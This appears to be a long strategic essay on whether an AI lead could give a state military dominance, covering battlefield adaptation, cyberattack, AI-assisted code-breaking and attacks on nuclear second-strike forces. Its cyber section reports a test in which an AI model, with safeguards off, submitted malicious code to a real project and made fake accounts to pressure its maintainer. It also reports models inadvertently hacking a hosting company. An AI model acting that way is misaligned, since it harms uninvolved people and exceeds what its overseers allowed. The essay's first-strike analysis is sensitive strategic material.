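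Weisiger uses the German conquest of France in 1940 as an example. The German plan was brilliant but risky, because the French and British commanders could have cut off and encircled the attacking army if they had understood the plan sooner. AGI might identify the best plan available and still be unable to make it safe.

Dispersal also limits what a clever plan can do. Modern firepower destroys any force that gathers in one place, so armies spread out, hide, and give up ground to gain time. An AI that could simulate the battle perfectly would find the way through such a defence with the fewest losses, but Weisiger expects those losses to be heavy anyway.

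Weisiger agrees that drone swarms acting at superhuman speed could overwhelm local defences. But any weapon that gives one side a large advantage becomes the enemy's most important target, and few systems survive for long within range of a great power's weapons. An army built around AI would therefore need constant replacements, and its factories' output would limit what it could do. Weisiger adds that AI well short of AGI can give armies much of the benefit of speed, which narrows the gap between the leader and a rival a year or two behind.

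This argument is persuasive if a superintelligence commands weapons much like today's, but less so if it has had time to redesign them, because the losses from attacking a prepared defence depend on the attacker's weapons. Tanks made trenches far easier to cross, and a new weapon might make it far easier to break through a dispersed army full of drones. But AI would also strengthen defences. Weisiger expects well-supplied positions with advanced AI to become even harder to take, which would help a state defend itself more than conquer others.

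### Planning more moves ahead

The best reason to think that intelligence could still matter greatly is that a side can recognise some traps only if it plans enough decisions ahead. Pruet and colleagues describe such traps and name changes in logistics as the classic case, but they don't work through an example. A simple one might go as follows.

An army supplies its front by a long road that carries 500 tonnes a day. A shorter road crosses a bridge that the enemy has been shelling, and one day the shelling stops.

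1. The army moves its convoys to the short road, which carries 800 tonnes a day.
2. It sends the trucks it no longer needs to another front.
3. It brings up an extra brigade, which raises the front's needs to 700 tonnes a day.
4. The enemy destroys the bridge.
5. The army goes back to the long road, but with fewer trucks it can deliver only 300 tonnes a day.
6. The enemy attacks a front that is 400 tonnes short every day.

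A planner that looks three decisions ahead sees only benefits. One that looks six ahead leaves the convoys where they are.

Planning further ahead takes much more computing capacity. With ten options at each decision, there are 1,000 possible sequences of three decisions and a million of six. If a planner checked every sequence, ten times the computing capacity would let it look only one decision further. A better planner ignores most of the bad options, and if it had to consider only two at each step, the same increase would let it look about three decisions further. So the quality of the AI may matter more than the number of chips.

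The plan also depends on events going as predicted. If the side setting the trap predicts each of the six steps correctly 90% of the time, all six go as expected 53% of the time. At 80%, that falls to 26%. The trap may still be worth setting. Pruet and colleagues point out that some traps bring a large gain if they work and only a small loss if the enemy declines them. In the example, the enemy risks only a few weeks of not shelling a bridge.

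An army that always keeps spare trucks and never depends on a single bridge would escape the trap without seeing it, though. Armies have such rules because human planners have never been able to see far ahead. The rules are also wasteful, so a weaker planner would have to keep more reserves everywhere and could do less with the rest of its forces. Against a well-run army, deeper planning seems likely to cause this steady loss of capacity more often than a sudden collapse.

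Machine planning exists, but it is at an early stage. *The Machine Staff* (Richards and Arrington, 2026) describes an AI system whose task at Nellis Air Force Base in 2025 was to build courses of action, the alternative plans that a staff offers its commander.

### How fast countermeasures came in Ukraine

Weisiger's claim that every innovation meets a counter-innovation is easiest to check in Ukraine, where both armies have capable engineers and strong reasons to work quickly.

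Ukraine received its first HIMARS rocket launchers from the United States in June 2022 and used them to destroy Russian ammunition depots far behind the front. Within a few months Russia had dispersed its depots and moved many of them out of range. By May 2023, Russian jamming was also sending some of the rockets off course.

Excalibur, an American artillery shell guided by satellite signals, lost its advantage much faster. Daniel Patt of the Hudson Institute, a think tank, told Congress in March 2024 that about 70% of the shells hit their targets when Ukraine first used them. Six weeks later, after Russia had adjusted its jammers, only 6% did.

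Small attack drones in Ukraine have gone through several rounds of countermeasures and adaptation. After a visit there, Scharre (2024) reported in *Four Battlegrounds for Artificial Intelligence* that most drones still relied on a radio link to a pilot, and that both sides were jamming it. During 2024 Russia began flying drones that trail a long fibre-optic cable, which jammers cannot affect. Both armies then hung nets over the roads they used most.

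Other advantages have lasted for years. Russia began launching Iranian-designed Shahed drones at Ukraine in September 2022. Ukraine shot many down from the start, but it didn't field cheap interceptor drones in large numbers until 2025. By October 2026 nearly half of Russia's long-range drones were jet-powered, which made them harder for interceptors to catch. At sea, Ukraine attacked the Russian fleet at Sevastopol with drone boats in October 2022. Within about a year Russia had moved many of its warships to ports further away. This reduced its losses but gave up much of the western Black Sea to Ukraine, which had hardly any navy.

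These few cases suggest that an advantage lasts weeks when the enemy can cancel it by adjusting equipment it already has, as with the jamming of Excalibur, but can last years when the enemy has to mass-produce something new. A superintelligence would presumably prefer weapons whose advantage lasts longer, but those also take the longest to build.

Biddle (2023) argued in *Why new tech hasn't revolutionized warfare in Ukraine* that change in the war had been evolutionary. According to SIWPS, a war studies institute at Columbia University, he reasoned that both sides had adapted their methods, which greatly reduced the net effect of new equipment. He made this argument in August 2023, when there were far fewer small drones than there are now. In Modern War Institute's *Modern War Journal* (2026), the institute's director, Colonel Patrick Sullivan, takes a stronger view of what has happened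 since, calling autonomy "a conceptual disruption". Both could be right, since drones can change how soldiers fight without giving either side a quick victory.

SCSP's *Offset X Evolved* (2025), from an American think tank on technology and security, treats the speed of adaptation as the real advantage. It predicts that a force able to change its equipment and tactics overnight will crush one that takes years to buy anything. This may be the most plausible way for superintelligence to matter on the battlefield. If one side introduces a new weapon every $n$ weeks, and each works for $c$ weeks before the enemy counters it, then on average it has

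$$\frac{c}{n}$$

weapons at any time that the enemy cannot yet counter. With one new weapon a year and six weeks of effect, the side has an advantage for six weeks in 52. With one every two weeks, it always has about three.

But AI would also help the enemy find countermeasures. If AI made both sides ten times faster, $c$ and $n$ would both shrink tenfold and their ratio would stay the same. The leader gains only from being faster than its rival, and the rival's job is easier in one respect, because it can study the wreckage of a weapon that it could never have invented.

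### What dominance would look like

Victories over weaker states are poor evidence of conventional dominance over a great power. Kane and Chaudhry write that the 2026 campaign against Iran made AI central to American warfighting. The campaign also showed how large an edge the United States has over Iran. China would have far better air defences than Iran, more missiles to fire back and a much larger industry to replace its losses.

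To dominate, the leading country would have to attack a skilled enemy in prepared positions and break through with few losses. Successful defence would not be enough. If AI let the United States sink an invasion fleet in the Taiwan Strait, that would be enormously important, but China might still be able to sink an American fleet near its coast.

Early victories are a poor test of a technological lead. Excalibur looked superb in its first weeks, and any war between great powers would open with many weapons that the enemy had never seen. A better test is whether the leader is still winning with few losses in the third or fourth month, after the enemy has studied the wreckage, changed its tactics and begun producing replacements.

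A government could get some of this evidence in peacetime exercises by giving a well-trained opposing force the details of its new weapons and several months to prepare. If the opposing force still lost nearly every battle, including ones where it had three or four times as many drones, the case for dominance would be strong. If it won as often as the mock Iraqis in the Mojave Desert, the leader would have a useful edge at most. Exercises are much less reliable for judging how quickly a real enemy would adapt, because the opposing force can use only the countermeasures that the leader's own people and AI have thought of.

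## Cyberattack and code-breaking

Cyberattack is the shortest route from a better AI model to a military effect. Unlike an AI-designed missile, a program that breaks into enemy computers does not need a factory or a test range, and its owner can copy it and send it across the world in seconds. The United States, China and Russia already have units that break into foreign networks, and these units could probably start using a better tool within weeks. If both sides' fielding delays are that short, the formula $W = L + F_r - F_l$ gives the leader an advantage for about as long as its AI lead.

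So far, though, cyberattacks have decided very little in war. Sulmeyer (2026) argues in *Artificial Intelligence and the Risk of Strategic Cyberattack* that this is because attackers have struggled to predict what their operations would do, to work around complicated secrecy rules, and to gather enough experts for sophisticated attacks on a large scale. Sulmeyer, who was responsible for cyber policy at the Pentagon under President Biden, expects AI to help most with the shortage of experts and less with prediction, which becomes harder the more an attack has to achieve.

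### The splendid first cyber strike

The most an attack could achieve is what Mitre calls a "splendid first cyber strike", which completely disables the victim's ability to answer with a cyberattack of its own. The phrase adapts a term from the Cold War strategist Herman Kahn, whose "splendid first strike" was a nuclear attack that left the enemy unable to hit back. Mitre doesn't set out what the cyber version would take, but it would need at least:

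- access to many separate systems, including ones that share little software
- an effect on all of them at nearly the same moment, before their operators can warn each other or disconnect
- no warning, so defenders must not notice any of the break-ins during months of preparation
- no surviving means of reply, whether on another network, in another country or already hidden inside the attacker's own systems

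Suppose the attacker has to disable $n$ systems and has a chance $p$ of success against each. If the outcomes are independent, the chance of disabling them all is $p^n$.

| Chance of success against each system | 10 systems | 50 systems | 200 systems |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 60% | 8% | Almost zero |
| 99% | 90% | 61% | 13% |
| 99.9% | 99% | 95% | 82% |

An attack that worked 99 times in 100 would be astonishing by today's standards, but against 50 systems it would still leave at least one working about 40% of the time if the outcomes were independent. Real outcomes are not independent, because systems that run the same software tend to fail together. An attacker who finds one very useful flaw could therefore do much better than the table suggests. A defender can reduce that risk by keeping a few systems that have nothing in common with the rest.

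The last requirement is probably the hardest to meet. In February 2024 American agencies reported that Chinese state hackers had kept access to some US infrastructure networks for at least five years. Disabling every military network in China would not remove that access, and the hackers could still use it from a laptop in a third country. The United States would have to find and remove it first, without China noticing, so a splendid strike requires near-perfect defence of American networks as well as a near-perfect attack.

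Russia came closest to a strike of this kind in February 2022. About an hour before its troops invaded Ukraine, its hackers disabled tens of thousands of satellite modems, some of which the Ukrainian armed forces relied on. The attack was sudden and simultaneous, but it hit only one company's network, and Ukraine had replacement links from Starlink within days. Cyberattacks played a small part in the following months, and an article by Nadiya Kostyuk and Erik Gartzke, cited in CNAS (2025), examines why.

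Even a completely successful cyberattack would leave the victim with its missiles, ships and troops, though it might have trouble coordinating them. Reaching nuclear command networks is a separate and harder problem.

### What models could do in 2026

By April 2026 Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview could find and exploit software vulnerabilities without human help, using flaws that let an outsider do something the owner did not intend. In June, intelligence agencies of the Five Eyes countries (the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand) warned leaders to prepare for AI-powered attacks on advanced systems. "The timeline is not years, it is months," they wrote, according to NTD's *AI-Powered Cyberattacks on Advanced Systems May Be Months Away, Intel Agencies Warn*.

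More than 100 companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, signed a similar warning in August, writing that organisations had a "limited window" to strengthen their defences (Axios, *OpenAI, Anthropic issue dire cyber threat warning*, 2026). Days later OpenAI announced that its Astra model had reached the company's "critical" threshold for cybersecurity and that only trusted testers would get access to the model's strongest abilities at first (Axios, *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs*, 2026). In the 2025 edition of OpenAI's safety framework, a model reached that threshold if it could find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended real systems without human help.

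AI companies may benefit from making their products sound powerful, but there have also been security incidents. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reports that in July OpenAI's models inadvertently hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and that OpenAI later admitted it could have reacted sooner.

Governments test these abilities too, mostly in secret. In *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI*, VandeHei (2026) reports that the National Security Agency (NSA), which breaks codes and intercepts communications for the US government, examines unreleased models more thoroughly than the public knows. The administration has rejected or pulled back several of these models.

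The UK AI Security Institute's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026) describes a July test of Claude Mythos 5 with internet access on and the safeguards against hacking off. The model submitted malicious code to a real software project and made fake accounts to pressure the project's maintainer. The institute says no harm resulted. A state planning a secret strike could not risk this behaviour, because one stray attack on a bystander might alert the target.

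Repairing a flaw takes longer than finding it, mainly because users have to install the repair. The NSA had reportedly used one flaw in Microsoft Windows for about five years before it warned the company. Microsoft released a repair in March 2017, and hackers published the NSA's tool a month later. In May the WannaCry attack infected more than 200,000 computers, 59 days after the repair became available. AI can write and test repairs much faster than people can, but somebody still has to take a hospital scanner or a ship's radar out of service to update it.

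Finding software flaws faster helps defenders when they are the ones finding them. METR counted a sharp rise in reported OpenSSL flaws, so people can now fix more of them.

### Code-breaking from July to December 2026

Modern encryption relies on mathematical problems that are easy to set and very hard to solve. For RSA, one of the oldest systems still in wide use, the problem is splitting a large number into its prime factors. Elliptic-curve cryptography, which protects much of today's internet, uses a different problem. A large quantum computer could solve both, so the US standards agency, NIST, has issued "post-quantum" standards. The main ones are based on lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions.

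Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) describes how the company's researchers used Mythos Preview in July to find better attacks on two cryptographic algorithms. Neither attack works on any system in use. The first algorithm was HAWK, a digital signature scheme and a candidate for a post-quantum standard. The model spent about 60 hours on it, according to eSecurity Planet's *Anthropic Says Claude Found New Attacks on HAWK and Reduced-Round AES*. The second was a version of AES, the most widely used cipher for bulk data, shortened from ten rounds of scrambling to seven.

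The September results concerned RSA, whose strength depends on the length of its keys in binary digits, or bits. The public factoring record had been 829 bits since 2020. PostQuantum.com's *RSA-896 Factored With Claude, 16 Days After RSA-260* (2026) reports that Eric Lu of Cognition reached 862 bits with an AI coding agent, and Stephen Weis of Anthropic then reached 896 bits with Claude. The agents adapted existing open-source software to graphics chips and ran it on idle machines.

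Weis warned that many organisations with large data centres could now break 1024-bit keys. This is believable, because the usual estimate of how the work grows with key length is that a 1024-bit key takes about 30 times as much effort to break as an 896-bit one. The 2048-bit keys in common use today would be about a billion times harder to break than 1024-bit keys.

In November Google DeepMind announced that its AI agents, guided by human experts, had found two weaknesses in 1024-bit RSA within weeks. According to Digg's *Google DeepMind announces AI-assisted research into two weaknesses in legacy 1024-bit RSA* (2026), one lets attackers bypass older protections on digital signatures and the other concerns factoring such keys in bulk. NIST had told US agencies to stop using keys of this length by the end of 2013, so the weaknesses mostly endanger old equipment.

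On 30 November Anthropic published four papers of results on lattices that an internal Claude model had found. One describes a new attack for quantum computers, though nobody yet has a quantum computer that could run it. The other three support the security of some lattice systems. The Cryptography Incident Review Group, a panel of cryptographers, found in its *Initial Assessment of Anthropic's Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026) that the attack does not break the US standards, but the group expected the attack to improve.

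The most important result is still secret. On 2 December the NSA and two other US offices announced that AI companies had privately disclosed discoveries affecting some encryption in current use. The offices saw no "immediate and widespread threat" (Matishak and Martin 2026, *Feds*), but the NSA told owners of the most sensitive government networks to move faster to post-quantum encryption. Three days later OpenAI and Anthropic said in a joint statement (Anthropic 2026) that their researchers had separately found weaknesses in the mathematics behind some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies said that the post-quantum standards were unaffected, and that they would not publish their methods.

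On the day of the NSA's announcement, Valsorda (2026), in *What to Make of the NSA Advisory*, inferred from the agency's advice that 256-bit elliptic curves were probably broken or much weaker than previously thought. Soghoian (2026), in *Silence at NIST, Panic on X*, reports that a source later told the security writer Bruce Schneier that one of these curves was broken. VandeHei reports that the companies have not cracked encryption but think they plausibly could with enough computing power.

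These accounts could all be true, because cryptographers call a system broken when any method takes fewer steps than expected. Breaking a 256-bit curve should take about $2^{128}$ steps. If a new method needed only $2^{100}$, a hypothetical machine doing $10^{20}$ steps a second would still take 400 years to recover one key. If the method needed $2^{80}$ steps, the same machine would take less than three and a half hours.

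The official view that US standards still hold is narrower than it seems. On 3 December, NIST (2026) said it remained confident in its post-quantum standards after assessing Anthropic's research. Soghoian points out that this statement appears to refer to the published lattice work, and that NIST is still assessing the older standards that most systems use.

### The reported pause

Google, OpenAI and Anthropic paused AI-powered cryptography research at the NSA's request, according to a Reuters story published by Geo News, *US NSA weighing restrictions on AI-powered cryptography work* (2026). Its two anonymous sources said the agency was also considering security clearances for researchers and a "first look" at significant findings. *NSA says it isn't slowing AI* (Barrett, 2026) reports that the NSA has since disputed the reports of a pause. OpenAI and Anthropic say in their statement that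 they have restricted access to the findings, but they don't mention a pause.

OpenAI's Sam Altman has said the government is right to decide how such research happens. Soghoian thinks restrictions will fail because foreign companies can do the same work, and told Reuters that "there is no way to maintain a monopoly over math". One Reuters source said the pause had delayed Anthropic by nearly two months, while some estimates put Chinese models only 90 days behind. If both figures are right, the pause used up about two-thirds of the American lead in this field. But publishing the research would also have helped China, and VandeHei reports officials feared China might steal it.

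### What a secret break would have been worth

Suppose one government had discovered a practical break of elliptic-curve encryption and told nobody. It could start with messages it had already recorded, which the NSA says adversaries are collecting for this purpose, in a release that Tsai (2026), in *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory*, quotes. If it has $A$ years of recordings, and its rival takes $T$ years to learn of the weakness and then $M$ years to change its encryption, it can read messages from a period of

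$$A + T + M$$

years. With five years of recordings, a three-month lead and a two-year change of encryption, that is seven and a quarter years of messages. The AI lead affects only $T$, so even a very short lead could be worth a great deal to an intelligence agency.

The move to new algorithms could be quicker in an emergency. OpenAI and Anthropic had planned to finish theirs in several years' time, but now aim for the first half of 2027. The cryptographer Matthew Green, quoted in Willison (2026), said in July that there could be no better time for AI to become good at breaking the old algorithms, because the world was already moving to new ones. Ten years earlier, no post-quantum standards would have been ready.

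Reading an enemy's messages is also not enough to win a war. Britain read much of Germany's Enigma traffic during the Second World War, and Germany never realised how much. This helped convoys avoid submarines, but the Allies still needed years of fighting and huge industrial production to win. In February 1942 the German navy gave its Atlantic submarines a better machine, and Britain could not read their messages for about ten months. The British also had to limit how they used what they learned, to protect the secret. For example, they would send out a reconnaissance plane before an attack so that the Germans would have another explanation for it.

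If each of the rival's keys took three and a half hours to break, a state could break about seven a day. That is enough to follow a few important targets, but far too few to read everything. A faster break might do more, because a state that can forge digital signatures could pass off its own software as a genuine update on many systems at once. This would meet the first requirement of a splendid strike. It would probably work less well against the most secret networks, since Matishak and Martin report that in its guidance the NSA tells operators of these networks to remove encryption methods that the government had not approved.

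One advantage of code-breaking over breaking into a network is that an attacker can test the method in private. *Some notes about Anthropic's new results* (2026), a post on Green's blog, points out that anyone can check a full attack by running it and seeing whether it recovers the key. Nobody can rehearse an attack on a foreign air-defence network in this way without knowing exactly how the network is built.

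A state that knows how to break an encryption method but keeps this secret leaves its own banks, companies and allies vulnerable. If it tells them to change their encryption, it also warns its rivals, and Valsorda took less than a day to guess what the NSA was worried about. Soghoian asks whether the NSA knew of these weaknesses before the AI companies did. If so, they may have stayed secret for years. A new secret of this kind would probably last months, because two companies found weaknesses separately in the same period and every capable model gives someone else a chance to find them.

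### How access wears out

Access to networks usually doesn't last as long as a mathematical break. Defenders cut it off when they update software and replace equipment, often without knowing that an intruder is there. If an attacker loses 5% of its hidden access each month, it has about 54% left after a year. A better model could keep finding new ways in, but each break-in gives the victim another chance to notice. Using the access tends to reveal it, so a state that wants a splendid strike can't safely use the same access for smaller attacks first.

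Isolated networks are a different kind of obstacle, because more intelligence does not create a connection to them. Stuxnet, the American and Israeli program that attacked Iran's uranium enrichment plant at Natanz, shows that a determined state can get into one. But it took years of preparation and destroyed only about 1,000 centrifuges, which Iran soon replaced. An AI might write such a program in hours, but the attacker would still need a person or a piece of equipment to carry it inside.

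One AI power could also mistake an ordinary computer failure for the start of an attack and strike back in desperation, as Wright (2026) worries in *The new Blob is even scarier than the old one*. Fear of a splendid strike would make this mistake more likely, because that power would expect to have only minutes to respond.

### Defence first, or the best model first

Richard Danzig, a former US Navy Secretary, argues that the first state to use AI in cyber operations gains an advantage that is "significant but perishable". In ChinaTalk's *Richard Danzig on AI and Cyber*, he recommends that the state use this advantage to repair its own systems before others attack them, and to hide exploits in opponents' software as a deterrent. He also thinks AI will improve unevenly, so governments should act now instead of waiting for superintelligence.

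The case for repair is stronger than the case for deterrence. A hidden exploit works only while it is secret, and a state that threatens to use one gives its opponent a reason to look for it. The state could refuse to say where the exploit is, but then the opponent might not believe the threat.

Burdette and colleagues at RAND think AI could shift the balance towards defence. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, whom Wright quotes, puts more weight on the United States' lead over China. He calls AI models "the decisive offensive and defensive tools in cyber space" and wants the United States to maximise that lead.

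These views differ mainly over whether a slightly weaker model finds the same flaws as the best one. If it finds nearly all of them, a rival a few months behind can fix most of the flaws the leader might exploit. If there are many flaws that only the best model can find, the leader can keep breaking into the rival's systems for as long as it stays ahead. The separate discoveries at OpenAI and Anthropic support the first possibility, but the two companies' models were close in ability, so the discoveries are weak evidence about a superintelligence facing a much weaker rival.

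Mathematical proof could eventually make the difference in intelligence matter less. AI is already good at writing proofs that a computer can check, and a proof that a program has no flaws of a certain kind holds against any attacker, however clever. But the proof covers only what its theorem states, and a superintelligence would look for whatever was left out. The post on Green's blog warns that such proofs depend heavily on how people state the theorem.

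Until such proofs cover most military software, McGuire is probably right that the best model gives its owner a real advantage in cyber conflict. A state with a lead of only a few months would do better to use it to fix flaws at home, because they stay fixed after its rival catches up.

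## Whether AI could defeat nuclear retaliation

A country that had sunk its rival's fleet and read all its messages could still lose its own largest cities in about 30 minutes, the time a land-based missile takes to fly between the United States and Russia or China. The rival needs only second-strike capability, the ability to answer a nuclear attack with a devastating nuclear strike. As long as the rival has this capability, the stronger country takes an enormous risk by threatening anything the rival would fight a nuclear war to keep, such as its territory or government.

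Fearon, in Kreps and colleagues, compares great-power wars before nuclear weapons to wrestling matches, which the stronger side wins. A conflict between nuclear powers is more like an auction, in which each side bids by accepting more risk of nuclear war. A state whose army is losing can still raise its bid, so how much each side cares about the outcome matters at least as much as how strong it is. AI could therefore make the leading state's military much stronger without giving it an advantage in this contest over risk.

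Nuclear weapons protect only what their owner would plausibly use them to defend. Goldstein and Salib (2025), in *Nuclear Deterrence in the Age of AGI*, point out that American weapons did not stop Russia from invading Ukraine, because Washington could not credibly threaten nuclear war over it. They expect a state that wins the race to AGI to fight proxy wars with little to fear. If the United States lost that race, it might no longer be able to resist Chinese expansion in the South China Sea, but it could still defend its own territory. To gain more, the winning state would have to take away its rival's ability to retaliate.

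### What an attacker would have to destroy

The table gives rounded estimates for 2025, based mainly on counts by the Federation of American Scientists. For the United States and Russia, the percentages are shares of deployed long-range warheads, and the rest are at bomber bases.

| | United States | Russia | China |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warheads in the military stockpile | 3,700 | 4,300 | 600 |
| Missile submarines | 14 | 12 | 6 |
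| Warheads on submarines | 58% | 37% | About 12% of the stockpile |
| Warheads on land-based missiles | 24% | 51% | Most of the stockpile |
| Long-range missiles in silos | 400 | 130 | Over 100, in about 350 silos |
| Long-range missiles on mobile launchers | None | 200 | About 100 |

Britain has about 225 warheads and France about 290, and each keeps at least one missile submarine at sea. The other four nuclear states have fewer than 200 warheads each.

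In peacetime, most of these weapons sit in places the attacker already knows, such as silos, ports, airfields and garrisons. Pimpale therefore thinks a surprise attack would be most feasible then. The attacker would have to find only the few submarines at sea, but would have to hit everything else before the defender could launch it. In a crisis, the defender would send more submarines to sea and move its mobile launchers out of their garrisons, which would make the attack much harder.

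### Why 99% is not enough

The arithmetic is the same as for a cyber strike. If a rival has 100 launchers and the attacker has an independent 99% chance of destroying each one, the chance of destroying them all is $0.99^{100}$, or about 37%. At 99.9% per launcher, it is about 90%. To have a 99% chance of destroying them all, the attacker would need about a 99.99% chance against each launcher.

Real failures often have a common cause, which makes complete success more likely but failure far worse. Suppose the whole plan works perfectly 99 times in 100, and the other time a software error makes every weapon miss. Each of the 100 launchers still has a 99% chance of being destroyed, and on average one still survives. But the chance that none survives is now 99%, compared with 37% when failures are independent, and there is a 1% chance that all 100 fire back.

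With missile defence, a first strike doesn't need to destroy launchers as reliably. Suppose the strike has a 99% chance of destroying each launcher, and each surviving launcher fires one missile. If the defence stops 90% of missiles, each launcher has a 0.1% chance of landing a hit, the same as if the strike were 99.9% reliable and there were no defence. But submarines carry many missiles. If the strike misses one American submarine with about 90 warheads, a defence that stops each warhead 99% of the time has a 40% chance of stopping them all.

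### Finding submarines

Seawater blocks nearly all radio waves and most light. Sound travels much further, but the ocean distorts it and is full of other noise. Modern missile submarines are so quiet that in 2009 a British one and a French one collided in the Atlantic, apparently because neither crew had detected the other.

During the Cold War, the US Navy tracked Soviet missile submarines by laying microphones on the seabed, particularly between Greenland, Iceland and Britain, and sending its own submarines to follow those the microphones detected. The commander of the US Pacific Fleet in the mid-1980s recalled that "we could do a body count". Submarines have become quieter since. Pimpale quotes a retired naval intelligence officer who said in 2018 that the United States could not be sure of finding Chinese missile submarines in a crisis, although they are noisier than Russian ones.

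Ships can also send out low-frequency sound and listen for the echo, which works even against a silent submarine. The range is about 50 to 100 km, so covering the Pacific all at once would take between 5,000 and 21,000 ships. The sound would also reveal each ship's position.

Satellites can search much larger areas. A moving submarine pushes water aside, and in some conditions this leaves a faint pattern on the surface that radar can detect through cloud and at night. The pattern is weakest when the submarine is deep and slow, which is how missile submarines usually patrol. Radar satellites would be more useful against Chinese and Russian submarines than against American ones in the open ocean, because Chinese and Russian submarines often stay in shallower, defended waters near home. However, radar cannot detect these patterns under sea ice, where Russian submarines often operate.

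Pimpale reports that lidar, which measures distance with pulses of light, can find submarines within 200 metres of the surface, and that China is working on a version that reaches 500 metres. Reaching that depth would be far harder, because even clear seawater absorbs or scatters roughly half the light every 20 metres. About a millionth of a pulse would survive the trip to 200 metres and back, and the light returning from 500 metres would be a billion times weaker still. Better software can pick a weak signal out of noise, but only if some of the light returns to the detector.

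Cloud also blocks lidar. Pimpale suggests that an attacker could wait for clear weather. But if there are eight submarines, and the sky over each is clear half the time, independently of the others, then all eight skies are clear on one day in 256. The attacker might have to keep a huge secret operation ready for most of a year while waiting.

A submarine's steel hull disturbs the Earth's magnetic field, but the disturbance falls with the cube of distance, so a detector needs eight times the sensitivity to double its range. Ordinary detectors can find a submarine a few hundred metres away. In 2017 Chinese researchers reported a superconducting detector that could do so at 6 km. Covering the Pacific would take about 1.5 million detectors with that range. Pruet and colleagues note that superconductors that work at higher temperatures would make such detectors more practical to deploy in large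 numbers.

Pimpale also considers neutrinos, particles that a submarine's reactor emits in vast numbers and that no shield can stop. They are hard to detect because almost all of them pass through the detector too. A recent experiment detected them with a target of only 3 kg, placed about 20 metres from a power station's reactor core. At 10 km the signal would be 250,000 times weaker, and a submarine's much smaller reactor would weaken it further. Pimpale hopes that quantum effects might make detectors vastly more sensitive, but nobody knows whether that is physically possible.

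American missile submarines sail from only two bases, in Washington State and Georgia, so the most promising way to track them is to have underwater drones wait outside and follow each one, rather than search the ocean. AI would greatly help the drones navigate and recognise their targets. Energy would remain a problem, because doubling a drone's speed takes about eight times the power, and diesel engines are noisy. A submarine could also lead the drone following it past friendly ships or sensors, a Soviet practice known as "delousing".

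The attacker must then destroy every submarine within minutes. According to Pimpale, a one-megaton nuclear depth charge sinks a modern submarine up to 2.25 miles away. If a missile arrives half an hour after the last sighting, a submarine moving at 20 knots could be anywhere in an area that would take about 26 such bombs to cover. Drones already following the submarines could attack with torpedoes instead, but the drones would all have to be in place at once.

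Experts disagree about whether future technology will favour submarines or the forces hunting them. In a 2026 interview with the podcast 80,000 Hours, Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment cited a paper by Tom Stefanick, which concludes that missile submarines will probably remain reliable for at least 20 years. Pimpale accepts that Stefanick may be right about rivals with similar technology, but thinks a state with a large AI lead could build a useful search network in two to four years. That seems believable for China's few submarines, which patrol a fairly small area, but much less likely for the American fleet, unless drones can follow its submarines from port.

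### Tracking mobile launchers

Mobile launchers are large trucks that each carry one missile. They are much easier to see than submarines, but they drive deep inside the defending country's territory. The United States has none, so China would not need to find any if it attacked.

A radar satellite now passes over a given region about every 30 minutes, according to Pimpale. In that time, a mobile launcher driving at 40 km an hour could reach any point in an area of roughly 1,250 square km. If satellites passed every minute, the area would shrink to 1.4 square km. The United States plans to launch the first satellites of a network for tracking moving vehicles in 2028. Tracking would still have to continue until the weapon arrived, because a launcher can drive several kilometres during a ten-minute missile flight.

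AI could help sooner by analysing the data that governments already collect, which people can't study fast enough. Winter-Levy notes that China parades its launchers through Beijing, so there are plenty of pictures to train a model on. Unlike a new satellite network, better analysis would be nearly invisible to a rival.

The rival's countermeasures could be very simple, as in this sequence from Pimpale:

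1. The rival covers remote roads with metal mesh, which blocks radar.
2. The attacker uses cameras that can see through the mesh, so the rival adds cloth.
3. The attacker builds satellites that detect exhaust gas leaking through the cloth.
4. The rival seals the tunnels or gives its launchers electric motors.

The mesh and cloth might take months to install, while the later steps would be expensive for both sides.

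Decoys and empty shelters are another option. In the late 1970s the United States planned to shuffle 200 MX missiles among 4,600 shelters, so that the Soviet Union would have to attack all of them, but it later abandoned the plan. If China built 23 shelters for each of 100 launchers, an attacker would face 2,300 targets, more than the number of long-range warheads the United States now deploys. Pimpale replies that this would turn a cheap mobile force into an expensive fixed one. It would, but the rival might gladly pay for it if the alternative was losing its deterrent.

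### Hitting silos

Silos are easy to find but hard to destroy, and they can launch their missiles within minutes. In 2006 the political scientists Keir Lieber and Daryl Press modelled a surprise American attack on Russia. According to Pimpale, they assigned 2,890 warheads to 799 targets, with several for each silo in case some missed or failed. The United States now deploys about 1,670 long-range warheads, though it has others in storage.

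In a 2017 paper, Lieber and Press argued that better accuracy was making silos more vulnerable. The yield needed to destroy a silo falls roughly with the cube of the miss distance, so halving that distance cuts the yield about eightfold. Pimpale reports their finding that a five-kiloton warhead could destroy a hardened silo if the missile's typical error was 50 metres, and that 0.3 kilotons would be enough if the error was 10 to 15 metres. Only half the missiles land within the typical error, so an attacker would still need several missiles per silo or better accuracy than these figures suggest.

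Smaller warheads would also kill fewer civilians. A 1986 study estimated that 500-kiloton explosions at American silos would kill 2 to 15 million people through fallout. Pimpale thinks a strike with very small warheads might kill tens of thousands, mostly soldiers, and that some leaders might find this acceptable. Pimpale's estimate fits remote silos better than the whole attack, which would also hit airfields, ports and command posts, many of them near cities.

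Of the ways AI could help defeat nuclear retaliation, better missile guidance depends least on new science. AI could improve the software, and armed forces can test missiles one at a time. But accuracy doesn't help if the other side launches its missiles before the attacking warheads reach the silos.

### Disrupting warning and command

The rival can launch before the attack lands only if its sensors detect the attack, its leaders understand what is happening and give an order, and the order reaches the crews. Lieber and Press assumed that Russian leaders would need at least 15 minutes to decide, but submarines close to the coast could fire missiles on low trajectories that reach targets 2,000 km away in about ten minutes. Warheads hidden in orbit might give even less warning, but putting them there would violate the Outer Space Treaty.

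An attacker could gain more time by hacking warning computers, jamming communications or killing the leadership. Pimpale guesses that killing the leaders would add about ten minutes while others confirmed their deaths and took over. Killing them would also remove the people who could surrender.

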